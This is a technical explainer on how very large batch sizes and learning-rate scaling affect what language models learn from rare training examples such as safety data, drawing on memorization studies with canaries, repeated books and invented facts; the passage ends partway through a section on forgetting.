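# How very large batch sizes affect learning from rare safety-relevant training examples

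## Batch size, gradient noise and what happens to a rare example

A neural network learns through many small corrections to its weights, the numbers that turn its input into output. Each correction is called a step. In a language model, the training software takes a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one), works out which change in the weights would reduce the error, and averages that change over the batch. The batch size is the number of examples or tokens in the average. Developers like large batches because they can split the work on each one across thousands of chips. The largest published training runs now average over roughly 30 to 130 million tokens per step.

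Safety data, meaning examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, to be honest or to withstand attacks found by red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), can be a tiny share of the training text. So can text that an attacker has planted. A larger batch contains more of these rare examples, but it also averages each one with more of everything else, which may drown out its effect. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies the batch size at frontier scale while tracking safety data, so the evidence is mostly indirect, and the analysis has to start from the arithmetic of a single training step.

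### What one step does

For each example i in the batch the software computes a gradient gᵢ. This is a list with one entry per weight, giving how fast the loss (the measure of prediction error) rises as that weight grows. Plain gradient descent then moves the weights against the average gradient:

change in weights = −(η/B) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B)

Here B is the batch size and η is the learning rate, which the developer sets. An exposure is one use of a given example, or of an example of a given kind, in training. Each exposure directly changes the weights by −η/B times the example's gradient.

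One chip can rarely hold a whole batch in memory, so the software processes the batch in pieces and sums their gradients before updating the weights, which is called gradient accumulation. *The Life of a Token* (2026) gives an example in which one chip can process 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens at a time, or 32,768 tokens, so a batch of 524,288 tokens takes 16 pieces. Batch size therefore refers to all the data used for one update, however many pieces it is split into. If a batch contains two copies of a text, both gradients are computed with the same weights, whereas if the copies fall in separate steps, the second gradient is computed with weights that the first has already changed.

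A batch is a sample of the data, so its average gradient differs from G, the average over all the data. This difference is called gradient noise. If the examples are drawn independently, the covariance of the batch gradient is Σ/B, where B is the batch size and Σ is the covariance matrix of single-example gradients, which describes how they vary from one example to the next. Making the batch sixteen times as large therefore reduces the variance of its average gradient to a sixteenth and the typical error to a quarter.

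In practice, the examples in a batch are often not independent, because training software packs long documents across neighbouring sequences and a single book can take up a good part of a batch. Arcee, the American company behind the open Trinity models, wrote a buffer that draws from many documents at random instead. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), a small test run without the buffer needed about twice the batch size to match the step-to-step loss variation of a run with it. If a rare kind of data, such as a folder of red-team transcripts, enters the data stream in one lump, it will be concentrated in fewer steps than if it were sampled at random.

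### The noise scale and the critical batch size

How much does a larger batch help? In 2018 McCandlish and colleagues proposed an answer that most later work starts from. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, restate the derivation. They approximate the loss near the current weights by a quadratic surface with curvature matrix H (the Hessian) and compute the expected loss after one step of plain gradient descent:

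expected loss ≈ L − η|G|² + (η²/2) × (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

The second term is the progress that the step makes. The last one is the penalty for overshooting, and noise adds to it in proportion to 1/B. The learning rate that minimizes the whole expression is

η_opt = η_max / (1 + B_noise/B), with B_noise = tr(HΣ)/GᵀHG

When B is far below B_noise, the best learning rate grows almost in proportion to the batch size, so doubling the batch halves the number of steps without requiring extra data. When B is far above B_noise, the best learning rate has nearly reached its ceiling η_max, and adding more examples to the batch has almost no benefit. The critical batch size marks the transition between these regimes. Beyond it, training with a larger batch takes noticeably more data to reach the same loss. *LIBRA* (2026), which describes a system for adjusting batch sizes during training, treats the critical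 batch size as a transition between saving time and saving data rather than a hard limit on convergence.

H takes too much compute to calculate for a large model, so practitioners drop it and use the gradient noise scale tr(Σ)/|G|², the summed variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the mean gradient. It is measured in examples, and when the batch size equals it, the noise and signal in the batch gradient are equally large. Practitioners can estimate it from gradient lengths at two batch sizes. The expected squared length at batch size B is |G|² + tr(Σ)/B, so two batch sizes give two equations, which can be solved for |G|² and tr(Σ). When training is spread over many chips, each chip's gradient gives the small-batch length and the average gradient over all chips gives the large-batch length.

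Dropping H is valid only if the loss surface curves equally in every direction. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, but language models are trained with adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's update. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, therefore measured the critical batch size directly on OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's open models. They started several branches from a saved checkpoint and trained each on 2 billion tokens, with the batch size multiplied by a different factor k and the learning rate by √k, a scaling suited to Adam. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose smoothed loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at every smaller batch size.

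For both the 1-billion and the 7-billion-parameter model, the critical batch size began near zero, climbed quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower, and for the larger model it did not follow the same trend. Merrill and colleagues chose the method's 0.01 tolerance arbitrarily, and they assume that a branch that has caught up after 2 billion tokens will not fall behind later.

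*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 433 training runs on models of 11 million to 1 billion parameters, with the noise scale recorded throughout. It defines the critical batch size as the size at which reaching a given loss takes 20% more data than at the smallest batch size. For language models and image generators, the noise scale underestimated the critical batch size, though by much less than Merrill and colleagues had found. For image classification, it overestimated it. Aach and colleagues suspect that part of the disagreement comes from differing definitions, since a batch size at which the loss merely recovers is closer to the largest stable size than to the largest efficient one. The critical batch sizes they measured for language models reached about a million tokens, in runs of 20 billion tokens, mostly with one random seed per setting.

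The paper also found that noise scales matched across model sizes at equal loss, so measurements on small models can inform estimates for large ones. It suggests that the standard estimate's error for language models likely comes from the heavy-tailed distribution of tokens. A few tokens are very common and most are rare, and this imbalance makes the loss surface curve much more in some directions than in others. On this explanation, the error is partly due to rare data.

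The useful batch size also changes during a run. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) reports that gradient noise grows with distance from the initial weights. This result comes from randomly perturbing the weights of small OLMo models, without any training.

### How large frontier batches are

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) used about 3.2 million tokens per step. The figures below for Llama 3 and MiniMax-01 come from *LIBRA*, and the figure for DeepSeek-V3 comes from *K2-Horizon* (2026). The rest come from the developers' own reports, which are the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) from the Chinese lab Moonshot, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Arcee report, and *K2-Horizon* itself.

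| Model | Tokens per step | Sequences per step |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 4, then 8, then 16 million | – |
| MiniMax-01 | 16 million, in doublings to 128 million | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | up to 63 million | 15,360 of 4,096 tokens |
| Kimi K2 | 67 million throughout | about 16,400 of 4,096 tokens |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 34 million | 4,096 of 8,192 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | up to 75.5 million | about 18,400 of 4,096 tokens |
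| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | up to 94.4 million | about 23,000 of 4,096 tokens |
| Trinity Large | 101, then 134 million | 12,288, then 16,384 of 8,192 tokens |

All of these models have public weights. For the strongest closed models the table is at best a hint.

*The Life of a Token* reports that the whole *Divine Comedy*, at about 125,000 tokens, fills 3.9% of a GPT-3 batch. It would fill 0.13% of a DeepSeek-V4-Pro batch. It is safer to measure these shares in tokens than in sequences, because DeepSeek packs several documents into one sequence and lengthens the sequences to a million tokens late in training. A batch of 94.4 million tokens would then hold only about 90 sequences.

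Most of these batches exceed the 17 million tokens at which OLMo's critical batch size levelled off. They may still be efficient, because other studies that Merrill and colleagues cite find that the critical batch size grows roughly as the square root of the amount of training data, and frontier runs use far more data. Hardware also affects the choice of batch size. Arcee, for example, moved to 16,384 sequences after 4.9 trillion tokens to raise throughput.

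The K2-Horizon team had planned to use 67 million tokens per step. To test this target, it scaled the batch size down for three small models and compared it with a batch half as large, picking the best of nine learning rates each time. Halving the batch lowered the final training loss by 2.7%, 5.1% and 3.4%. On held-out text, the gain was only 1.1% and 0.4% for two of the models, and the third showed none. The team still halved its target. A batch of 67 million tokens may therefore be somewhat too large for a run of 15 trillion, but the held-out results make that a weak conclusion.

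### Counting the exposures

Suppose a training set has 268 million sequences (2²⁸, to be exact), and one in 100,000 is of some rare kind. A single pass over the data then contains about 2,684 exposures to that kind. The batch size has no influence on this number. What it changes is how the exposures fall into steps. A random batch of B sequences contains at least one rare example with probability 1 − (1 − p)^B, where p is the frequency of the rare kind, and multiplying by the number of steps gives the third column here:

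| Batch size (sequences) | Steps | Steps with a rare example | Average injection gap | Rare examples in such a batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 262,144 | about 2,670 | 98 steps | 1.01 |
| 16,384 | 16,384 | about 2,476 | 6.6 steps | 1.08 |
| 262,144 | 1,024 | about 950 | 1.1 steps | 2.83 |

The injection gap is the number of steps from one batch with a rare example to the next. At 4,096 tokens per sequence, the three rows correspond to 4 million, 67 million and 1.1 billion tokens per step. The second is Kimi K2's batch size, and the third is about eight times the largest batch size in the table of published runs.

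From the first row to the second, the number of steps containing a rare example falls by only 7%, so these examples still mostly arrive one at a time. They begin to appear together in the same batch only at a billion tokens per step. How many appear together depends on the product of p and B. If a kind of example made up one in 1,000 sequences, each batch of 16,384 would already contain about 16 of them.

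Per-batch density, the share of one batch that the rare kind takes up, falls much more steeply. A lone rare example is 0.1% of the smallest batch and 0.006% of the middle one. This drop makes it seem that large batches drown out rare examples, but it is misleading on its own because the number of steps between exposures falls by the same factor. The average gap between exposures is about 100,000 sequences in the first row and 108,000 in the second. If forgetting depends on the number of steps between exposures, larger batches protect rare examples. If it depends instead on how far common data move the weights during that gap, the number of steps is a poor guide, and the learning rate must also be considered.

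### The learning rate decides what an exposure is worth

Since one exposure moves the weights by η/B times its gradient, the effect of a larger batch size B depends on how the learning rate η changes with it. Three simple options are to leave the learning rate alone, raise it with the square root of the batch size, or raise it in proportion to the batch size. If the batch grows from 1,024 to 16,384 sequences, an exposure moves the weights a sixteenth as far as before in the first case, a quarter as far in the second, and just as far in the third.

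A small model, offered purely as an illustration, turns this into outcomes. Let some behaviour depend on one direction in weight space that only the rare examples affect. Suppose that at a batch size of 1,024 each exposure closes a thousandth of the remaining distance to the ideal weight. After 2,684 exposures the following share of the distance is left:

| Batch size | Learning rate unchanged | Square-root scaling | Proportional scaling |
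|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 16,384 | 85% | 51% | 7% |
| 262,144 | 99% | 85% | 7% |

With the same data and the same number of exposures, the model has either nearly learned the behaviour or barely begun to learn it. The figure of a thousandth is arbitrary, and changing it would change the percentages but not their order.

In plain gradient descent, each exposure's effect shrinks by the same factor for common and rare examples. But a pattern that appears in every batch gets so many exposures that the model can learn it well even if each one has a quarter of the effect. A pattern with 2,684 exposures in total may need all of them at full effect.

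A comparison between batch sizes is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was held constant. If both runs train on the same data, the one with the larger batch takes fewer steps. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives an example from routine model training. Its two models each trained on 6.3 trillion tokens in their first phase, one with 512 sequences per step and the other with 1,024, so the first made twice as many updates. The models also differ in architecture and learning rate, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of batch size.

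For the same number of steps, a larger batch uses more data. Over 16,384 steps, a batch of 1,024 sequences yields about 168 rare exposures and a batch of 16,384 yields 2,684. If the learning rate is the same, the expected total push on the weights from rare examples is also the same, because there are sixteen times as many exposures and each counts for a sixteenth as much. An experimenter who reports that the larger batch taught the rare behaviour just as well in the same number of steps has therefore used sixteen times as much rare data.

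Equal learning rate is a separate condition that can be combined with either of the other two. If the learning rate and the amount of data are both equal, the larger-batch run takes fewer steps and its weights move less, so the result reflects the learning rate as much as the batch size. The K2-Horizon test probably has the fairest design, with equal data and a new search for the best learning rate at each batch size. The experimenter still has to decide which loss the search should minimize.

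In practice, the learning rate is scaled closer to the square root of the batch size than in direct proportion to it. Merrill and colleagues used the square root in their branches. Tao and colleagues, who increased the batch in stages from 1 to 24 million tokens, found that an exponent of 0.53 kept the loss curve smoother than 0.5 did. They stress that the critical batch size can show when a larger batch is still useful, but does not determine which learning rate to use with it. Both teams trained with Adam, so each exposure's contribution to the weight update is no longer simply η/B times its gradient.

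### A rare kind of example has its own noise scale

The learning rate can't always be scaled in proportion to batch size to keep every exposure at full effect, because common data limit how high it can go. Past the critical batch size for common data, a proportional increase would overshoot in the directions that matter most for the average loss. The rare examples may be far from any such limit, as a short derivation shows. This derivation, too, is an illustration and doesn't describe a real network.

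Take again a direction along which only examples of frequency p have any gradient, and let each of them have the same component a. For a randomly drawn example the component is a with probability p and zero otherwise. Its mean is pa and its variance is p(1 − p)a². Dividing the variance by the squared mean gives the noise scale along this direction:

p(1 − p)a² / (pa)² = (1 − p)/p

The size of the gradient cancels out, and so does the curvature, because there is only one direction to consider. For one example in 100,000, the noise scale is 99,999 sequences, or about 410 million tokens at 4,096 tokens each. Variation among the rare examples can only raise this figure. OLMo's measured plateau of 4,096 documents is about 1/24 of the 99,999 sequences.

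According to the formula for η_opt, when the batch grows from 1,024 to 16,384 sequences, the best learning rate rises fourfold for a direction with a noise scale of 4,096 and almost fourteenfold for the rare direction. A developer who tunes on average loss will pick a rate near the fourfold increase, and each rare exposure will then have about a quarter of its former effect. A batch can therefore be past the point of diminishing returns for most of the data and still far below it for a rare subset.

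Much of the gradient from a real rare example, such as a refusal, lies along directions that common text also moves, because the example is written in ordinary English. This overlap lowers the example's effective noise scale and lets it benefit from what the model has learned elsewhere. It also allows interference, which the illustration leaves out, in which updates made for common data undo what the model learned from rare data.

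Some evidence suggests that no single learning-rate scaling rule suits every direction in parameter space. In a simplified quadratic model, *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) derives that the scaling which preserves performance shifts from square-root to linear as a direction's curvature rises relative to its noise. In an accompanying language-model experiment, increasing the batch size sixteenfold partway through training left the model with a higher loss than small batches would have. When the experimenters kept small-batch updates in just the sharpest 0.001% of directions, up to 59.5% of that gap disappeared over the next 8% of the run, whereas doing so in an equal number of random directions made hardly any difference. The harm from a large batch can evidently be concentrated in very few directions. However, these were the most sharply curved directions, and a direction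 that only rare data affect would tend to look flat in the average loss. The experiment therefore supports the general principle but doesn't establish what happens to rare examples.

Merrill and colleagues trained one 1-billion-parameter OLMo model with a fixed batch of 1,024 documents and another with 4,096, on the same amount of data. After a final phase of declining learning rate, their training losses were nearly equal, at 2.5486 and 2.5506. The gap was wider on the correct answers to a set of question-answering tests, where the smaller-batch model scored 1.000 bits per byte and the larger-batch model 1.019 (lower is better). With a single run of each kind, that could be chance, but it hints that two batch sizes can perform alike on average and differ more on a particular kind of text.

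The average loss would not reveal a problem with examples as rare as one sequence in 100,000. Suppose the larger batch raised the model's loss on those examples by 10, about the difference between predicting each token with near certainty and giving it a chance of one in 22,000. The average loss would rise by 0.0001, a hundredth of the tolerance Merrill and colleagues used when deciding that two batch sizes performed equally well.

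## Planted secrets and repeated books: verbatim memorization at different batch sizes

Research on privacy and copyright offers some of the most direct evidence on rare examples. Researchers put a text into the training data a known number of times and then test whether the model can reproduce it word for word, which is called verbatim memorization. This is only a stand-in for learning from safety examples, since no developer needs a model to recite its refusal examples. But the cause of memorization is clear when the planted text is a random number, because the model could only have learned that number from the planted copies.

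### Two older ideas

In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar and colleagues (2017) trained image and speech networks with batches of 256 examples and with batches of a tenth of the training set. Both kinds of network fitted the training data about equally well, but the large-batch ones did worse on new data. Keskar and colleagues proposed that the noise of small batches moves the weights out of sharp minima, where a slight change in the weights raises the loss steeply. On this view, gradient noise discourages a network from fitting single examples too exactly, and larger batches weaken this effect. In *Train longer, generalize better*, published the same year, Hoffer and colleagues argued that large-batch networks did worse mostly because they received fewer updates. The same dispute arises in later experiments on memorization.

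Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) questions whether fitting single examples is a fault. It argues that when data has a long tail, the most accurate possible model has to memorize examples that it can't predict from the rest of the data. In such data, a few kinds of example are common and a great many are so rare that each appears only once or twice in the training set. A learning algorithm can't tell whether a single example is a labelling error or the only sample of a real kind that will appear again. If the algorithm ignores it, the model will probably get the next case of that kind wrong. Each omission lowers accuracy by about that kind's expected share of future data, which is tiny, but there are so many rare kinds that the losses add up.

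If both ideas are right, a large batch could make a model worse on average but still help it retain an unusual refusal or, equally, a stranger's credit card number.

### Canaries in small recurrent networks

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, measured memorization with canaries, which are random sequences planted in the training data. They added a sentence such as "The random number is 281265017" to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small recurrent network, an older type of language model, to predict the text one character at a time. Afterwards they ranked the planted number against every other number of nine digits by the probability that the network gave it. The rank determines a score:

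exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted canary)

The exposure score measures how easily an attacker with access to the network could guess a number, not how often the network saw that number in training. Each extra point halves the number of guesses needed. With a billion possible numbers, the score runs from 0 to about 30, and numbers that the network never saw have a median score of 1. Computing a billion probabilities is slow, so Carlini and colleagues usually fitted a curve to a sample of them, which is why some estimates exceed 30.

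For the batch-size test they trained networks of five sizes, measured in units per layer, with batches of 16 to 1,024. Each score is the average of ten networks:

| Network size | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 9.9 | 12.3 | 14.2 | 15.7 |
| 100 units | 4.3 | 6.2 | 11.7 | 14.0 | 21.0 | 21.8 | 23.2 |
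| 150 units | 6.9 | 14.4 | 19.2 | 25.9 | 26.4 | 30.8 | 26.7 |
| 200 units | 9.0 | 14.1 | 18.9 | 32.5 | 28.8 | 26.0 | 27.0 |
| 250 units | 6.4 | 14.6 | 21.3 | 35.4 | 31.2 | 26.0 | 24.4 |

The effect is large. At 200 units, a score of 9.0 puts the canary at about the two-millionth guess, and a score of 27.0 puts it at about the seventh. Networks of the same size were trained for the same number of epochs (passes over the data) and reached nearly identical training and test losses. The difference therefore did not show up in the average loss, much as the arithmetic for rare examples would suggest.

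Equal epochs also mean an equal number of exposures to the canary, so the number of exposures can't explain the result. The number of steps did differ, with the smallest batch size, 16, taking 64 times as many as the largest, 1,024. Carlini and colleagues don't give the learning rate for this test. With plain gradient descent and the same learning rate at both sizes, each exposure at 1,024 would have moved the weights only a sixty-fourth as far as at 16, which should have made the canary harder to memorize. Something must have more than offset this, whether a higher learning rate, an optimizer that rescales updates, or less forgetting between exposures.

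Another experiment in the paper makes the last of these plausible. Carlini and colleagues switched off shuffling, so that the canary appeared at the same point in every epoch, and computed its score after every batch. The score jumped after the batch with the canary and drifted down over the batches without it. A larger batch leaves fewer updates between jumps, so the score would fall less if the drift depends on the number of updates.

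The evidence gives less support to the older explanation, that gradient noise limits overfitting. Carlini and colleagues also tried weight decay and dropout, two standard methods for preventing overfitting, and neither noticeably reduced memorization of the canary. Gradient noise could work differently from those methods, but if small batches reduced memorization simply by limiting overfitting, one would expect weight decay and dropout to help at least a little.

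The score also doesn't rise steadily. In the two largest networks it peaks at a batch size of 128 and then falls, from 35.4 to 24.4 in the 250-unit network. Less noise should not produce a peak, but two opposing effects could. For example, larger batches might reduce how much learning is undone between exposures, while the learning rate eventually becomes too low for the batch size. This remains a guess without the learning rates.

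These networks had around 600,000 parameters and passed over the same small text many times. Carlini and colleagues also planted canaries in the training data of Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, which trained on about a billion sequences. A canary that appeared once left no measurable trace. One that appeared 10,000 times, or about once in 100,000 sequences, reached a score of only 10, meaning it was about a thousand times likelier than a random alternative but still far from extractable. The test used only one batch size, but it shows how weakly a model can memorize rare data when it doesn't pass over that data many times.

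### Repeated books in a billion-parameter model

Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, came closer to modern practice. They trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 83 billion tokens, 98% from educational web pages and 2% from public-domain books. Groups of 500 book passages, each 8,192 tokens long, appeared from 1 to 128 times in the data. Four runs used batches of 60, 120, 180 and 240 sequences, with the same total number of tokens and the same share of book text in each batch.

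To test recall, Xu and colleagues prompted the model with part of a passage and compared its next 500 tokens with the original. Their main measure was Rouge-L, the length of the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the original. Unrelated passages score about 0.18. Larger batches raised the score, mostly for passages the model had seen more than 32 times. The scores for the smallest and largest batches differed by at most 0.15, or 75 of the 500 tokens.

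The runs also differed in ways that make the cause hard to identify. The gap in the third column is the number of steps divided by 128. Perplexity, in the last column, is roughly the number of next tokens that are plausible under the model, so lower is better.

| Batch size | Steps | Average gap for a passage seen 128 times | Held-out perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million tokens | 170,005 | 1,328 steps | 18.71 |
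| 1 million | 85,002 | 664 steps | 18.75 |
| 1.5 million | 56,668 | 443 steps | 20.74 |
| 2 million | 42,501 | 332 steps | 22.86 |

The model trained with the largest batch had 22% worse perplexity on ordinary text but was better at reproducing books verbatim. Carlini and colleagues compared networks of nearly equal quality, but here only the models trained with the two smaller batch sizes are that close.

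The learning rate may explain the largest-batch run's poor perplexity. The appendix lists a rate of 0.0003, falling to a tenth of that, alongside a batch size of 60 sequences, and gives no separate values for the larger batches. If all four runs used this rate, as seems likely, the largest-batch run took a quarter of the steps without taking larger ones, so its weights had much less opportunity to move. Merrill and colleagues saw almost no penalty from far larger batch sizes in OLMo models, so 2 million tokens per step is not necessarily harmful in itself, although the length of a run also matters.

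The rise in recall is more surprising because the learning rate was held constant. Each exposure to a book passage should have had less effect in the larger batch, although Adam, which these runs used, rescales updates and would partly offset this. The most likely explanation is again that common text had less chance to overwrite what the model learned from a passage, since the model took 332 steps between two copies instead of 1,328, at the same learning rate. Xu and colleagues suggest either that the noise of small batches acts as a regularizer or, following Hoffer and colleagues, that fewer updates both harm generalization and favour memorization. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Another run at a batch size of 2 million tokens, with the learning rate doubled in line with square-root scaling, would have helped.

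The finding that batch size matters mainly above 32 repetitions also depends partly on the measure. In the smallest-batch run, passages seen once scored 0.181 on Rouge-L and passages seen eight times scored 0.183, both no better than unrelated text. But the perplexity of the true continuation was 26.0 for passages seen once and 12.7 for those seen eight times, so the model had learned a good deal from eight exposures, though not enough to recite the passages. Batch size could affect learning in that range without changing Rouge-L.

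Another experiment in the paper shows the difference between recall and learning more clearly. Xu and colleagues moved the repeated text 4,000 tokens into the sequence, behind a random excerpt from another book. After 128 exposures, a model with 8 billion parameters had a perplexity of 3.6 on the text, compared with 82 for text seen once, but Rouge-L stayed at 0.18. Larger models also start to recite earlier, after about 16 exposures at 8 billion parameters compared with about 64 at 1 billion. The batch-size comparison covers only the smaller model, so the threshold of 32 may not hold generally.

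The paper contradicts itself on language coherence. According to the main text, smaller batches made the generated text more coherent, but according to the corresponding figure's caption, larger batches improved coherence for passages with few repetitions. The contradiction doesn't affect the recall result, but it means the study can't be used as evidence about coherence.

### One random string in every batch

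A larger batch has the opposite effect when the number of steps is the same. Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, trained models from 70 million to 13 billion parameters to memorize strings of 1,024 random letters. The models first learned which letters the string used and guessed among them, then learned the letter at each position. In one experiment, the same string appeared once in every batch of 1, 4, 16 or 64 sequences, and all the other sequences were fresh Wikipedia text. The models memorized the string more slowly when batches contained more Wikipedia text.

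Here every step includes exactly one exposure to the string, whatever the batch size, so a larger batch can't shorten the injection gap. It does reduce the string's share of the average gradient, from all of it to a sixty-fourth. Speicher and colleagues list one learning rate for each model and no separate rates for different batch sizes. If the rate stayed the same, each exposure would move the weights a sixty-fourth as far under plain gradient descent, so slower memorization is expected. The extra Wikipedia text may also have interfered, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

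Two variations help narrow down the cause. Speicher and colleagues cut one string into as many as 64 pieces and trained on them as separate sequences in one batch, which barely changed the speed of memorization. They also trained on a single sequence per step, hiding a random string of 256 tokens inside longer and longer stretches of Wikipedia text, and this slowed memorization. The speed evidently depends on how much other text is averaged with the rare tokens, while the number of sequences in a batch matters little on its own.

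When Speicher and colleagues trained a model on one random string after another, for 50 epochs each, its accuracy on each string began to fall as soon as training moved to the next. As the model trained on more strings, it forgot them more slowly and memorized new ones more easily. A model with 1 billion parameters needed 29 epochs to reach 99% accuracy on its first string but only 8 after it had memorized fifteen others. How much a model forgets rare data at each step therefore depends on what it has learned before and on what it learns from the other updates.

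### How hard each example pushes

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, makes it easier to vary how much a single example changes the model. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on several datasets containing secrets. In one, MedCase, each example is a medical case with an invented patient identifier, and the model learns to give the diagnosis. After training, they gave the model only the identifier and asked for the diagnosis, which only a model that had memorized the pairing could supply. Another dataset consists of student essays that contain names, email addresses and phone numbers. The main score measures how well an outsider could tell secrets in the training data from unseen ones, from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation).

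A higher learning rate led to more memorization in 14 of 15 series of runs. To test whether this was merely the result of more training, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared runs at the same training loss. On MedCase, higher rates still led to more memorization. Even after training loss had reached zero in every run, scores based on the probability the model assigned to the secret differed by 0.3 to 0.4 between the lowest and highest rates. The gap shrank to about 0.1 or less when the score compared that probability with the one from a twin model trained at the same rate on other data. Much of the effect was therefore a general rise in confidence, and a smaller part was specific to the training examples.

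Ustaomeroglu and colleagues then trained on the examples one at a time, in random order, taking one step on each. They compared this with their usual recipe, which used batches of 16 medical cases or 8 essays at the same learning rate. On MedCase, one pass of single-example steps produced as much memorization as seventy epochs with batches. They attribute this to each example's contribution to the update, which is sixteen times as large when a step uses only one case.

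The total push on each case can't be the explanation. Seventy epochs gave each case 70 exposures at a sixteenth of full strength, equivalent to about 4.4 full-strength exposures, while the single pass gave it one. The extra push evidently did not increase memorization, perhaps because an example's gradient shrinks once the model predicts it well, so later exposures add little. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues guess that a large push stores more of an example before updates for other examples erase it, but they haven't tested this.

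The result was reversed on the essays, where several epochs with batches led to more memorization than one pass of single steps. The likely reason is the length of the documents. In MedCase the loss covers only the diagnosis, typically about six tokens, so a step on one case trains only on the secret. In an essay the loss covers every token, so a phone number is a small part of the average even when the batch is a single essay. This agrees with the result for random strings inside longer text. For safety data, it means a short refusal in a long conversation may have only a weak effect on the update at any batch size, unless the developer restricts the loss to the refusal.

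The results of these studies are still in tension. At a fixed learning rate, shrinking the batch from 16 to 1 increased the memorization of diagnoses, whereas in the book experiment enlarging the batch increased recall, probably also at a fixed rate. Both results could hold if a larger batch weakens the effect of each exposure but also reduces forgetting between exposures. A brief fine-tuning run on a small dataset leaves little time for forgetting, so the weaker effect of each exposure would lower memorization overall. In a long pretraining run, with over a thousand steps between copies, the reduction in forgetting may matter more. None of these experiments measured both effects in the same run, so the tests with invented facts, where researchers can track learning and forgetting separately, provide stronger evidence on this point.

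### Rare examples inside an easy majority

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also built a case close to Feldman's long tail. They wrote questions about 2,000 dossiers of invented job applicants, and most could be answered from the dossier. The other 1% to 10% were about the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the text, so the model could answer them only by memorizing the answers. The experiment used only one batch size, 16. When favourite-number questions make up 1% of the examples, about one step in seven includes at least one of them at this batch size.

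At that share, or 20 examples, the model memorized the numbers far more strongly than when it trained on the same 20 examples alone. This was because the majority prolonged training, not because it made the numbers easier to learn. It kept the average validation loss falling, so the run lasted about ten epochs instead of one, and the model saw the minority again in each epoch. The size of the effect is uncertain. In three runs, the smallest model gave the secret 99, 2,459 and 8,671 times the probability that a model trained on other dossiers gave it. At shares of 5% and 10%, training on the mixture and training on the minority alone led to similar memorization.

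But more exposures don't always lead to more memorization. In a similar mixture with medical cases as the 1% minority, the secret's probability stayed at chance through 129 epochs at a low learning rate. At the normal rate, its relative probability rose about 4,400-fold in 24 epochs. These are single runs, but the difference is so large that step size must have mattered more than the number of exposures.

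The benefit to the medical minority disappeared in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, because they learned the majority within an epoch or two and training stopped. Pretraining usually involves only a few passes, and the developer fixes the number of exposures in advance when mixing the data. The mechanism is therefore more relevant to fine-tuning on a small dataset, where a stopping rule based on average loss also determines how often the model trains on its rarest examples.

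Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also replaced the random numbers in the 1% minority with answers that followed a rule the dossiers never stated. Memorization stayed near chance when the rule was simple enough for the model to learn, but rose when the rule was too hard. A refusal policy is more like a rule than a random number, so a batch size that is good for memorizing canaries isn't necessarily good for teaching refusals.

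## Invented facts in OLMo: weaker learning per exposure, slower forgetting

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured learning and forgetting separately by tracking made-up facts step by step through training.

The experiment uses 120 encyclopedia-style passages that GPT-4 wrote about things that don't exist. One describes a government of Mars that signs a pact with one of Jupiter's moons. Each passage has fifteen test sentences, called probes, of three kinds. An exact probe repeats a sentence from the passage, a paraphrased probe rewords it, and a composed probe draws on several sentences. Every probe ends in a short target phrase, such as the name of the pact, and its score is the log probability the model assigns to that phrase.

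Chang and colleagues then resumed training OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters from checkpoints. The larger model's checkpoints were saved after training on 177 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Forty passages appeared ten times with identical wording, at intervals of 100 steps. Another forty appeared on the same schedule but with new wording each time, and the last forty appeared only once. Each passage replaced some ordinary text in one sequence of the batch. After these 1,000 steps, the models trained for 1,500 more on ordinary text alone, and the probes measured how much they forgot.

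### Effectivity and retainability

The log probability of a target phrase jumps after an exposure, but the jump takes several steps to complete, because the optimizer carries part of each gradient over into later updates. Chang and colleagues therefore look for the highest value within 50 steps of the exposure. Writing ℓ for the log probability of the target phrase, they define effectivity as the rise up to that peak:

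effectivity = ℓ(peak after the exposure) − ℓ(just before the exposure)

Retainability is the share of the total gain that remains t steps after the last peak:

retainability(t) = [ℓ(t steps after the last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)] / [ℓ(last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)]

It starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the model is back where it was before it ever saw the passage.

Retainability falls almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Between steps t₁ and t₂, the model loses about a × log₁₀(t₂/t₁) of its original gain, where a is the decay constant. With a = 0.25, it loses a quarter of the gain between steps 10 and 100 and another quarter between 100 and 1,000. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, although the formula they fit is logarithmic.

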